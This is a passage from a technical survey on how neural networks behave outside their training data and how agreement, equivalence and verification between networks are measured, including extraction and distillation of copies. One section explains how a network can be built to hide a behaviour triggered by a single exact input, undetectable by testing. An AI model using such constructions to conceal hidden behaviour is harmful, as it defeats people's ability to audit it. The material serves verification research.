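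Some inputs, such as time, can grow past their training range in practice. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to a network that predicts a disease score from a brain scan and a time. It reports that limiting behaviour of this general kind can begin as little as a few years beyond the observed time points.

### What determines the slope

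A ReLU network must eventually become linear along a ray, but the proof doesn't rule out that this happens only at enormous distances. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that it happens almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. When they fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions there, R² was always above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. They also proved that in very wide two-layer networks, the gap between the slope and its final value shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. The final slope depends on the direction and the training data, so the data still influence predictions far away.

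The activation function, the nonlinear function inside each neuron, strongly affects a network's output outside its training range. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks to compute x² from examples between −3 and 3. At x = 3 the curve has a slope of 6, so a ReLU network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9 and gives about 27 at x = 6, where the correct answer is 36. With sigmoid neurons, whose outputs level off in both directions, the network's predictions flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, the output at x = 200 was about 1,100 instead of 40,000. All three networks fitted the training range almost exactly.

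Linear continuation is correct when the target is also linear. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network can learn |x| and extrapolate it with almost no error if the training range includes the corner at zero. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide two-layer network can learn a linear function of *d* inputs everywhere from 2*d* examples, one in each direction along *d* perpendicular axes. A linear model needs only *d* independent examples. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, errors were much larger when the training data covered only some directions, such as when certain inputs were always negative.

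An output isn't wrong just because the input is far from the training data. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives how far beyond the training range stable extrapolation is possible, given how regular the target function is. It also points to scientific applications in which networks generalise much further than pessimistic guarantees would suggest.

Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity to a fixed mean and spread, removes the unlimited growth. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves this for the output of infinitely wide networks, averaged over random starting weights. Some training sets make this average grow without limit in networks without layer normalisation, but a single such layer anywhere in the network keeps it bounded for every training set. In small experiments with five seeds, ordinary ReLU networks continued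 the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of normalised networks quickly levelled off.

Ziomek and colleagues also show that the architecture alone doesn't guarantee bounded outputs. A network with layer normalisation can have weights that fit the training data perfectly and still produce unbounded outputs, but in their theory gradient descent doesn't reach those weights. Here inductive bias controls outputs far from the training data, which the data alone don't determine.

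### Falling back on a constant

Kang and colleagues changed the content of the inputs instead of making their numerical values larger. They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then tested them on less familiar inputs, such as sketches instead of photographs, blurred faces, and skin images from another country. They used a discriminator to score how unfamiliar each set of inputs was. As the score rose, the networks' predictions came closer to a single constant output.

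This constant was often close to the best constant guess, the prediction that would minimize average training loss if the network had to give every input the same output. The best constant guess is the share of each class among the training labels under cross-entropy, and the average target value under squared error. Some of the networks predicted a number together with its standard deviation, and for these the best constant guess has a large standard deviation. Their predicted standard deviations grew on unfamiliar inputs, so the pattern isn't just all outputs shrinking towards zero.

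The evidence from product reviews is weaker than the rest. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model misclassified, which probably selected for low-confidence predictions.

They attribute the pattern to what happens inside the layers. Each layer multiplies its input features by its weights and adds biases, which don't depend on the input. During training, the weights and the features of training inputs come to line up along a few directions. The features of an unfamiliar input line up less well, so multiplying them by the weights gives smaller numbers. The next layer receives a weaker signal and weakens it further. The biases stay the same size, so by the last layer they dominate the output.

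For example, suppose 60% of the training labels are "cat" and 40% are "dog", and the final biases are ln 0.6 and ln 0.4. A familiar cat photograph adds 4 to the logit for "cat" and subtracts 4 from the logit for "dog". The table shows what happens as these contributions shrink.

| Contributions from the features | Gap between the logits | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and −4 | 8.41 | 99.98% |
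| 0.4 and −0.4 | 1.21 | 77% |
| 0.04 and −0.04 | 0.49 | 62% |
| 0 and 0 | 0.41 | 60% |

Kang and colleagues checked these steps on rotated digits and noisy CIFAR-10 photographs. As the rotation or noise increased, the signal in the later layers became smaller, and less of it lay along the weights' main directions. They also calculated the network's output with the features near the end set to zero, so that only the biases contributed, and found that it was close to the best constant guess. The reason the biases should encode that guess is less clear. For a simplified network, they proved that the final bias depends on the labels of the training examples nearest the decision boundary, so it matches the overall label mix only if those examples are representative.

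Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) also reported smaller final-layer features for unfamiliar images in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) found that the features of such images cluster near the origin.

Kang and colleagues describe two exceptions. The first was adversarially altered digits, which produced larger features than ordinary digits and predictions further from the constant, even though the discriminator could distinguish the two. They suggest that the attack aligns the features with the weights. The second was a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces moved its predictions towards the constant, but adding speckled noise moved them away from it, towards older ages. The network may have learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

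### Larger inputs and stranger inputs

Some researchers find that confidence approaches certainty far from the data, while others find that it falls towards the best constant guess. Rocha and colleagues consider both findings correct, and attribute the difference partly to softmax probabilities being bounded. But the networks in Hein and colleagues' theorem also end in a softmax, and their confidence still tends to 1. Normalisation layers don't explain the difference either, since Kang and colleagues saw similar shrinkage in networks with and without them.

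A better explanation, from Pearce and colleagues, is that the two results use different meanings of "far". Multiplying an input by α multiplies a ReLU network's features by roughly α, while replacing the input's content with something unfamiliar usually makes the features smaller. Both can happen in one network. In the example with slopes of 0.3 and 0.1, an unfamiliar input at a distance of 1 has a logit gap of only 0.2 and a confidence of 55%. Multiplying that input by 50 raises the confidence to 99.995%.

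So the theorems and experiments don't contradict each other, but networks only tend towards a constant output. Hein and colleagues measured the average confidence of ordinary networks on several kinds of valid image. With ten classes, a network that reverted completely to the best constant guess would have a confidence of about 10%.

| Images | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the same dataset | 99.1% | 94.9% |
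| Clothing (for MNIST) or house numbers (for CIFAR-10) | 65.4% | 80.0% |
| Smoothed noise | 46.3% | 82.5% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Confidence was lower on unfamiliar images, but still far above 10%. The CIFAR-10 network was slightly more confident on noise than on house numbers, although noise looks much less like its training photographs. Deliberate alterations that kept pixel values within the valid range raised confidence to almost 100%.

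Hein and colleagues then added noise images to the training data and penalized confident answers on them. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on noise fell to 10.0%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. The task therefore did not require high confidence on noise, and ordinary training had not constrained it. Confidence on house numbers also fell, from 80.0% to 32.7%, although the added images contained none. Hein and colleagues found confidence harder to reduce on images whose structure resembled the training data. On photographs from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with other classes, it fell only from 76.4% to 76.1%.

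### Language models with little to go on

A prompt consists of tokens from a fixed list, so it can't be multiplied by 50, but its content can become uninformative. For next-token prediction, the best constant guess gives each token a probability equal to its frequency in the training text.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that language models rely more on these frequencies when the context gives them little information. In every family they examined (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia), a single direction in the space of the model's final internal state encodes the token frequencies. The size of the state's component along this direction gives a number λ, and the prediction takes the form

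probability of a token ∝ (frequency of the token)^λ × (evidence from the context)

If one token is 100 times as common as another, its frequency gives it a 100-fold advantage when λ is 1, a 10-fold advantage when λ is 0.5, and none when λ is 0.

In encyclopedia passages, λ started high and fell as the context accumulated. It stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens, and jumped again when they switched to a different article partway through. Larger models generally had lower values. For Llama-3.1-70B, λ became slightly negative in long contexts, which means that this component favoured rare tokens. But λ describes only one part of the prediction, so a high value doesn't mean that the context has no effect on the prediction.

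Fine-tuning can change how a model answers unfamiliar questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, some of which required knowledge the model lacked. When the correct answers to those unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, the model's predictions on new unfamiliar questions approached an even spread. When the answers were half B and half C, its predictions approached that split.

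In another experiment, they labelled the unfamiliar questions "I don't know", and the model gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. This didn't happen when they put the same number of these labels on randomly chosen questions, so the effect depended on which questions had the label, not just on how many.

A constant distribution over the next token can still produce varied text. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) describes language models that, when uncertain, repeat themselves, produce monotonous lists or make up facts. Among the models tested, larger ones tended towards the more complex of these behaviours.

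### Agreement by shared default

If two networks fall back on the same constant output, they will agree on unfamiliar inputs even if they have no skill in common. Suppose two classifiers learned from data with 60% cats and 40% dogs, and both give exactly those probabilities for every distant input. On those inputs, their agreement is 100% and the KL divergence between them is zero. Both figures would be the same if one classifier could recognise cats and the other had learned only the proportion of cats.

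The accuracy of such a network is also a matter of luck. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examines networks that predict the label of a new row from a table of labelled examples. If a row is so unfamiliar that the network spreads its attention evenly over the examples, the prediction no longer depends on the row. The network then predicts the same label for all such rows, and its accuracy on them is the share that happen to have that label.

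Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, added noise to photographs drawn equally from 16 categories and tested three image classifiers on them. At one fairly high noise level, AlexNet labeled 92.32% of the images "bottle" and GoogLeNet labeled 85.71% "bottle", while VGG-16 labeled 62.50% "dog".

If the networks saw the same images, AlexNet agreed with GoogLeNet on at least 78% of them and with VGG-16 on at most about 45%. But AlexNet was right on at most about 14% of the images, because only one in 16 showed a bottle. The high agreement between AlexNet and GoogLeNet doesn't reflect similar accuracy on clear photographs, where GoogLeNet's 81.7% was closer to VGG-16's 89.9% than to AlexNet's 70.0%.

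Geirhos and colleagues note that the networks' most common answers didn't match the category frequencies in the training data, and conclude that the networks weren't defaulting to those frequencies. The top answers alone can't establish this, because a network that assigns almost equal probability to every category will still always output the one that is slightly ahead. A tiny difference between two networks' constants can therefore make their top answers disagree completely.

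Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it can reveal when two networks agree because both default to the same answer. AlexNet and GoogLeNet would both label about 79% of the images "bottle" even if their answers were statistically independent, so agreement of around 80% on these images would be no evidence that they respond to the same things.

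## What it means for two networks to be the same, and what can be shown

Whether two networks count as the same depends on what has to match and on which inputs. Two networks that label nearly every noisy photograph "bottle" agree on those photographs, but few people would call them the same. Researchers use several definitions of sameness, and some require far more evidence than others.

### Definitions, from matching weights to equal accuracy

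An extraction attack copies a network by sending it inputs and recording its outputs. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sets out a range of goals for such a copy. It dismisses the strictest, identical weights, as unreachable because many sets of weights compute exactly the same function. Reordering the hidden neurons doesn't change the outputs, and in a ReLU network neither does rescaling them. In the two-pixel network, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) feeds the logit for "left" with a weight of 2. If we replace it with ReLU(10x₁ − 10x₂) and a weight of 0.2, the logit is the same for every input. A more sensible definition counts two networks as the same if reordering and rescaling the neurons of one produces the other, which guarantees that their outputs match on all inputs.

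Two networks are functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if they give identical outputs for every input in that set, whatever their weights. The extra neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) outputs zero for all actual pixel brightnesses, so the two-pixel networks with and without it are equivalent on actual pixels. But the two networks give opposite answers to (1,000, −40), so they are not equivalent on all pairs of numbers.

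Exact equality is too strict for many purposes, such as checking a compressed copy of a network. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) uses two looser definitions. Two networks are ε-equivalent on a region of input space if their outputs differ by less than ε for every input in the region, and top-1 equivalent if their top answers match for every input in the region. Neither implies the other. If one network's logits are 0.52 and 0.48 and the other's are 0.48 and 0.52, each logit differs by only 0.04, but the top answers differ. If one network's logits are always 100 times the other's, the top answers always match, but the logits can be far apart.

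Fidelity is an average over inputs from a stated distribution, so it allows some mismatches. If only the top answers have to match, fidelity is the same as agreement. Jagielski and colleagues point out that the right distribution depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a copy to repeat the original's mistakes would use natural data, while someone who wants to prepare adversarial examples on the copy would use altered images. A functionally equivalent copy has perfect fidelity on every distribution over the stated set of inputs.

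The loosest definition is equal accuracy on the task, which doesn't require the networks to make the same mistakes. Accuracy can conflict with fidelity to the original network, because a faithful copy has to be wrong wherever the original is wrong.

| Definition | What must match | On which inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights up to reordering and rescaling | the weights | all, automatically |
| Functional equivalence | the exact outputs | every input in a stated set |
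| ε-equivalence | the outputs, to within ε | every input in a stated region |
| Top-1 equivalence | the top answer | every input in a stated region |
| Fidelity | the outputs or top answers, on average | random inputs from a stated distribution |
| Equal task accuracy | the share of correct answers | labelled inputs from the task's distribution |

### How to read an agreement score

The accuracies of two networks set bounds on how often they agree. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained networks that get 55%, 75% and 95% of test inputs right. The 55% and 95% networks can agree on at most 60% of inputs, because the better network is right and the worse one is wrong on at least 40%. The 75% and 95% networks must agree on at least 70%, because their mistakes cover at most 25% + 5% = 30% of inputs and both are right on the rest. This higher agreement doesn't make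 the 75% network a better copy of the 95% one, because neither learned from the other.

If the error rates of two networks are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is at least |a − b| and at most a + b (or 100%, if that is lower). Klabunde and colleagues describe a score that places the observed disagreement *d* within these limits:

(d − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

A score of 0 means the networks are as alike as their accuracies allow, and 1 means they are as different as possible. If the 55% and 95% networks agree on 55% of inputs, they disagree on 45%, which is halfway between the limits of 40% and 50%, so the score is 0.5. If the 75% and 95% networks agree on 75%, they disagree on 25%, which is halfway between 20% and 30%, so the score is again 0.5. By this measure, 55% agreement for the first pair is equivalent to 75% for the second.

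Cohen's kappa makes a different correction. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if the networks gave each answer as often as they do, but independently of each other, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

This correction doesn't remove agreement that comes from both networks being right. Suppose two networks are each right 95% of the time on ten equally common classes, with independent mistakes spread evenly over the wrong classes. They agree on about 90.3% of inputs, and pₑ is 10%, so κ is 0.89, which looks like a close match even though the networks share nothing except their accuracy.

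Stanton and colleagues use a control experiment to separate imitation from accuracy. They train one student network to match a teacher, and a second student in the same way to match an independent teacher. If the second student matches the first teacher about as well as the first student does, the match comes from general accuracy rather than imitation.

With more than two networks, pairwise scores can understate how many inputs get conflicting predictions. If ten networks each misclassify a different 1% of inputs, any two of them disagree on only 2% of inputs, but 10% of inputs get conflicting predictions across the ten. Klabunde and colleagues list a measure for each figure. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which any of the networks disagree, and discrepancy is the largest share on which any two disagree.

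None of these corrections accounts for how easy the inputs are. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high similarity on one set of inputs may only mean that those inputs were easy to classify, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to amplify differences. Jagielski and colleagues ranked the test images in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, by how typical they were. Under the best ranking methods, nearly all of the 90 networks trained on the collection gave the same answers on roughly the most typical half of the images, so a comparison that used only those images would have found almost no differences.

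### What a sample without disagreements proves

Suppose two networks agree on all 5,000 inputs drawn at random from some distribution. If their true rate of disagreement on that distribution is *r*, the chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − r)⁵⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.06%, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.06%. For *n* draws the limit is about 3/n, which gives 3% for 100 draws and 0.0003% for a million. A single disagreement in 5,000 draws would raise the limit to about 0.095%.

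The calculation makes no assumption about the networks' architecture, their training or the number of input dimensions, but the inputs must be drawn independently and must not have been used to adjust either network.

A bound on the disagreement rate limits how often the networks disagree, but doesn't show where. At a rate of 0.06%, a billion inputs from the same distribution would still include about 600,000 disagreements. Someone looking for disagreements also won't draw inputs at random. Gilmer and colleagues' sphere network made no errors on 20 million random points, which puts its error rate below about one in 7 million, but an attack still found errors.

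The limit applies only to *P*, the distribution that supplied the probe inputs. To extend it to a different distribution *Q*, we need to know how much more likely *Q* makes any input than *P* does. If the density of *Q* is never more than *W* times the density of *P*, the disagreement rate under *Q* is at most *W* times the rate under *P*, because the rate is the total probability of the inputs on which the networks disagree, and switching to *Q* multiplies the probability of each by at most *W*.

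This can be useful when *W* is small. If a tenth of the probe inputs are photographs from a new camera, *W* for that camera is at most 10. If the two networks then agree on all 5,000 draws, the upper bound on their disagreement rate for that camera's photographs is 0.6%.

In high dimensions, *W* can be enormous even when the distributions look alike. For example, an image might have 1,000 independent pixels, each white with probability 50% under *P* and 55% under *Q*. The ratio for one pixel is at most 1.1, but for an all-white image the ratios multiply to 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁴¹. Even with 78 pixels, *W* is large enough to make the limit of 0.06% useless by raising it above 100%.

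An all-white image would practically never occur under either distribution, so *W* overstates the danger, but the real danger can still be large. Suppose the two networks disagree on exactly those images that have 552 or more white pixels. Under *P*, images have 500 white pixels on average, and the networks would disagree on only about 0.056% of them. Under *Q*, the average is 550, and they would disagree on about 46%.

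If *Q* produces inputs that *P* never produces, no value of *W* is large enough, and the sample sets no limit on disagreement on those inputs. For example, the two-pixel network and its altered version would agree on any number of real pairs of brightnesses and still give opposite answers to (1,000, −40).

### Differences that take too many queries to find

A tester doesn't have to draw inputs at random. But Jagielski and colleagues prove that for some networks, no way of choosing inputs is efficient. Their proof uses a small building block made from three ReLU neurons:

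ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − b) − 2 ReLU(x − (a + b)/2)

As *x* increases, this function is zero up to *a*, rises to a peak halfway between *a* and *b*, falls back to zero at *b* and stays there. We can add up one such bump for each of *k* pixels, with each bump scaled to a height of 1, then subtract *k* − 1 and apply another ReLU. The result is positive only if every pixel is close to the peak of its bump.

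Grey levels are whole numbers, so each bump can be narrow enough to respond to a single level. The network then outputs zero for every image except those with one particular combination of levels in the *k* pixels. There are 256ᵏ combinations, and each query that returns zero rules out only one of them. A tester may therefore need about 256ᵏ queries to distinguish such a network from one that always outputs zero. For four pixels, the network needs 12 neurons for the bumps and one to combine them. The worst case is about 4.3 billion queries for four pixels and about 10²⁴ for ten.

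There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce a network like this, but someone who wanted to hide a behaviour could build one. Cryptographic constructions can also hide differences between networks from any efficient test that uses only inputs and outputs.

Some networks are hard to copy even though nobody designed them to be. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof about deep networks with random weights. For a broad class of learning methods, including gradient descent, the number of examples needed to copy such a network grows exponentially with its depth. The proof doesn't apply directly to trained networks, because their weights aren't random.

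### Reading the weights

A tester who can read the weights can find some differences that random inputs would almost never reveal. Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, mainly studied networks with one hidden layer that take *n* binary inputs and output 0 or 1. They asked how to tell whether such a network outputs 0 for every input. This is closely related to comparing two networks, because their outputs *f* and *g* are equal exactly when ReLU(f − g) + ReLU(g − f) is zero.

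In one constructed network, ones in a group of input positions raise the output, and ones in another group, twice as large, lower it by twice as much per position. The network answers 1 only if the smaller group contains more than twice as many ones as the larger group. If the groups have 100 and 200 positions, a random input has about 50 ones in the smaller group and 100 in the larger. With 100 ones in the larger group, the smaller would need more than 200, which is more than it can hold. The chance that a random input gets the answer 1 is below 10⁻²³. Someone who looked at the weights could produce that answer immediately by setting the smaller group to ones and the larger group to zeros.

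Czumaj and Sohler's test chooses some input positions and hidden neurons at random and reads only the weights that connect them. It then checks whether this smaller network, with its output lowered slightly, returns 0 for every input. The number of weights the test reads depends on the accuracy required, not on the size of the network.

The test reliably accepts networks that always answer 0 and reliably rejects networks that are far from doing so. A network is far if it would still answer 1 to more than a share δ of inputs even after we changed a share ε of its weights. Networks between these two cases may pass or fail. In a large network, the test might well miss a difference that depends on a dozen neurons, because changing a few weights would remove it.

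The result is also theoretical for now. With ε at 0.1 and an error probability of one third, the sample size given in the proof is over 350 million input positions, far more than most networks have.

Even with access to the weights, a tester still has to specify which inputs count. The definition of "far" counts all possible inputs equally, with δ as a share of them, and this makes a test of fixed size possible. Czumaj and Sohler also considered the case in which δ is measured under an unknown distribution that the tester can only sample. They proved that the amount of information any test has to read then grows almost in proportion to *n*.

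### Proving equivalence on a region

Formal verification aims to prove that a statement holds for every input in a region, or to find an input for which it fails. Instead of running a network on single inputs, a verifier calculates what the network does to a whole set of them. The multiplications and additions in each layer turn a box of inputs into another flat-sided shape, which is easy to describe exactly. The ReLU step is harder:

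- If a neuron's total is negative for the whole set, its output is zero.
- If the total is positive for the whole set, the ReLU changes nothing.
- If the total can be either, the verifier has to split the set in two or replace the result with a larger, simpler shape that contains it.

Splitting keeps the calculation exact, but the number of pieces can double at each such neuron. Using a larger shape is faster, but the verifier may then fail to prove a true statement.

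To verify that two networks are equivalent, it helps to track the difference between them directly. Suppose one network outputs 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and a compressed copy outputs 1.98 ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are brightnesses between 0 and 1. The first output ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1.98. From these ranges alone, we can conclude only that the outputs differ by at most 2. But the difference is 0.02 ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is at most 0.02. Differential verification tracks the difference between two networks layer by layer. It works best when the networks have similar weights, as a network and its compressed copy often do.

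Early equivalence verifiers could handle only very small networks. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) describes a previous method that handled cases such as a pair of digit classifiers with 64-pixel inputs and 84 ReLU neurons in total. The first version of the paper's own method took about 15 hours on nine test problems. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues introduced VeryDiff, a tool for differential verification. In eight of nine comparisons on ε-equivalence, it was typically more than ten times as fast as existing tools. On pruned networks (networks made smaller by removing some weights) that classify sprays of particles at CERN, the European physics laboratory, it was typically over 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier.

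Verification also requires a region of inputs that can be described explicitly, usually by a set of linear inequalities. Nobody can describe the set of all images of handwritten digits this way, so the region is usually a small box around a particular image or the box of all possible pixel values. Almost every image in the larger box looks like static, so if a verifier finds one on which two digit classifiers disagree, it may have nothing to do with digits.

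### Why exact equivalence is hard to verify

A claim that two networks differ on a particular input is easy to check by running both networks on it. Problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check form a class called NP. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues proved that finding a violation of ε-equivalence between ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Proving that no violation exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete. In a 2024 paper, Teuber and colleagues proved the same for top-1 equivalence.

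Jagielski and colleagues prove that exact equivalence is hard to test, even with full access to the weights. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. For example, the list might be 3, 5, 8 and 13. A network with four inputs, each 0 or 1, can add up the numbers whose inputs are 1. Three ReLU neurons can then make the output positive if the sum equals the target and zero otherwise. If the target is 17, no selection works, so the network is equivalent to one that always outputs zero. If the target is 16, the two networks are not equivalent, because 3 + 13 and 3 + 5 + 8 both give a positive output.

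There are 16 selections to check with four numbers, and about 10³⁰ with 100 numbers. A fast general method for testing whether two networks are equivalent would also solve the subset-sum problem quickly, and nobody has found a subset-sum method that stays fast when the numbers have many digits.

*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is coNP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in coNP) even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. The difficulty comes from the ReLU step. Without it, a network only multiplies and adds, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that the standard verification questions become linear programs, which computers can solve efficiently.

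These results describe the hardest cases, so they don't rule out fast verification of many practical networks. They also don't specify how fast the verification time must grow in those cases. For that, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain type of logical formula can be true. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the size of the formula.

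In October 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The two companies announced their results on the same day, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). OpenAI's model found an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the proof checker Lean confirmed a slightly weaker time limit than the one in OpenAI's paper, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. The algorithm takes more than polynomial time, so it doesn't settle whether every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm (the P versus NP question).

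The proofs of NP-completeness and coNP-completeness don't use the hypothesis, so they still stand. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can verify equivalence in polynomial time in every case. But the Lean-checked refutation removes the support for some more precise results that assumed the hypothesis. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) studied how hard it is to decide whether a ReLU network ever gives a positive output. For a network with ℓ layers and *d* inputs, whose description has length *N*, known algorithms take roughly N^((ℓ−1)d) steps. The paper concluded from the hypothesis that no algorithm could have an exponent that grows fundamentally more slowly. That argument no longer rules out a much faster algorithm.

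The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't automatically provide one. Any verification problem of this kind can be translated into 3-SAT, but the translation may make it much bigger. For example, if solving a formula of size *M* takes 2^(M^0.9) steps, and a verification problem of size *N* becomes a formula of size *N*², the total is 2^(N^1.8) steps, which is worse than exponential in *N*.

### Equivalence on confident inputs

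Top-1 equivalence is hard to prove over a large region partly because it is usually false there. If compression shifts a decision boundary even slightly, the original and compressed networks give different answers for inputs between the old and new boundaries. Verifiers have therefore mostly proved top-1 equivalence for small regions around chosen inputs.

Teuber and colleagues (2024) propose requiring the same top answer only on inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. This makes the proof easier because it excludes inputs near a boundary, where the top two logits are nearly equal and a tiny difference between the networks could change the answer. If the original network gives its top answer a probability of at least 90%, that answer's logit is ahead of every other logit by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If each of the copy's logits is within about 1.1 of the original's,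 no other answer can overtake it. At 99% confidence, the lead is at least about 4.6, so the logits can differ by up to about 2.3 without changing the top answer.

Teuber and colleagues found that differential verification doesn't help with ordinary top-1 equivalence, which they argue is a basic limitation of the approach. It does help when equivalence is required only on confident inputs. For that version, VeryDiff certified 327% more test cases than α,β-CROWN, and the proofs can cover much larger parts of the input space.

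The restriction relies on the network's own confidence, which can be misplaced. Teuber and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining their method with training that makes confidence more accurate. High confidence also doesn't mean that an input resembles the training data. Hein and colleagues' classifiers were almost 100% confident on noise that had been altered to make them confident, so a proof over all confident inputs must also cover such noise. A pair of digit classifiers could fail the test by confidently disagreeing on noise, even if they agreed on every handwritten digit.

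## How faithful reconstructed, distilled and simplified copies are

Researchers copy a network by rebuilding it from recovered weights, distilling it into a student network, or simplifying it so that it is easier to study. For most networks, they cannot prove that a copy matches the original on every input, so they usually report how often the two agree on a sample of inputs. But each kind of copy can match the original closely on one set of inputs and poorly on another.

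### Reconstructed copies of small classifiers

Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, copied eight small classifiers in two ways. The first was to assemble a copy from partly recovered weights and then train it on the original's top answers. The second was distillation. Six of the originals classify artificial points that fall into clusters, and the other two classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Half of the originals use ReLU and half use leaky ReLU, which multiplies a negative total by 0.01 instead of replacing it with zero.

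The study has three measures, all of them forms of agreement with the original:

- Agreement on evaluation inputs, which come from the same source as the original's training data.
- Agreement on noise, averaged over two pools of 5,000 probe inputs. One pool spreads points evenly over the smallest box that contains a reference sample of the data. The other draws from a bell curve with the data's mean and three times its standard deviation.
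- Agreement on evaluation inputs that seem to lie far from a decision boundary. To estimate the distance, Biswas and colleagues moved away from each input in eight random directions and looked for a change of label.

Each table cell gives the reconstructed copy's percent agreement, then the distilled copy's. The 256-neuron ReLU network appears twice, once for each search method used to reconstruct it.

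| Original | Evaluation inputs | Noise | Far from a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, 32 neurons, ReLU | 99.3, 96.1 | 21.7, 33.0 | 99.1, 97.3 |
| Clusters, 32 neurons, leaky | 100, 98.6 | 58.8, 37.6 | 100, 100 |
| Clusters, 56 neurons, ReLU | 100, 100 | 53.0, 53.0 | 100, 100 |
| Clusters, 56 neurons, leaky | 100, 100 | 61.2, 51.3 | 100, 100 |
| Clusters, 256 neurons, ReLU, first search | 100, 100 | 43.4, 33.4 | 100, 100 |
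| Clusters, 256 neurons, ReLU, second search | 100, 100 | 49.0, 33.4 | 100, 100 |
| Clusters, 256 neurons, leaky | 100, 100 | 28.4, 37.4 | 100, 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 832 neurons, ReLU | 56.4, 50.3 | 33.7, 21.7 | 60.1, 52.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 832 neurons, leaky | 58.3, 52.9 | 33.8, 22.5 | 62.9, 54.9 |

In five of the nine comparisons, both copies matched the original's answer on every evaluation input but on only 28% to 61% of the noise inputs. The third measure adds little to the first. For the CIFAR-10 networks, about 90% of the sampled photographs counted as far from a boundary, so the two measures cover nearly the same images.

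The perfect scores in those five comparisons are weaker evidence of faithful copying than they seem, because the original and the reconstructed copy both classified every evaluation input correctly, and two networks that make no mistakes must agree. A network trained on the true labels, without access to the original, would also have scored 100% if it had learned the task.

A one-dimensional example shows how such networks can differ on noise. Suppose each input is a single number, with one class between −0.9 and −0.7 and the other between 0.7 and 0.9. The original switches its answer at −0.4 and the copy at 0.5, so they agree on every input from either class. They disagree between −0.4 and 0.5, which is half of the range from −0.9 to 0.9, so they agree on 50% of noise inputs spread evenly over that range.

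Testing on more inputs from the clusters would not reveal this. In 32 further runs on the 56-neuron and 256-neuron networks, Biswas and colleagues found no disagreement on 5,000 inputs. In runs where they kept those inputs out of fitting and selection, this result limits a copy's disagreement rate on the clusters to about 0.06%, with 95% confidence. The limit doesn't apply to noise, most of which falls where the clusters have few or no points.

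### What chance would give

The noise scores are raw agreement, so part of each could be chance. Two networks that label inputs independently and use all *K* classes equally often agree on 1/K of inputs, which is 50% for two classes and 10% for ten. Chance agreement is higher when both use the same class unusually often, as AlexNet and GoogLeNet did with "bottle". Suppose two CIFAR-10 classifiers each label half of the noise inputs "frog" and spread the rest evenly over the other nine classes. If their labels were independent, they would agree on about 28% of the inputs, so a score of 34% would be only slightly better than chance.

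In the one-dimensional example, the original assigns 28% of the noise to the left-hand class, and the copy assigns 78%. If their answers were independent, they would agree 38% of the time, so the observed agreement of 50% gives a Cohen's kappa of only 0.20.

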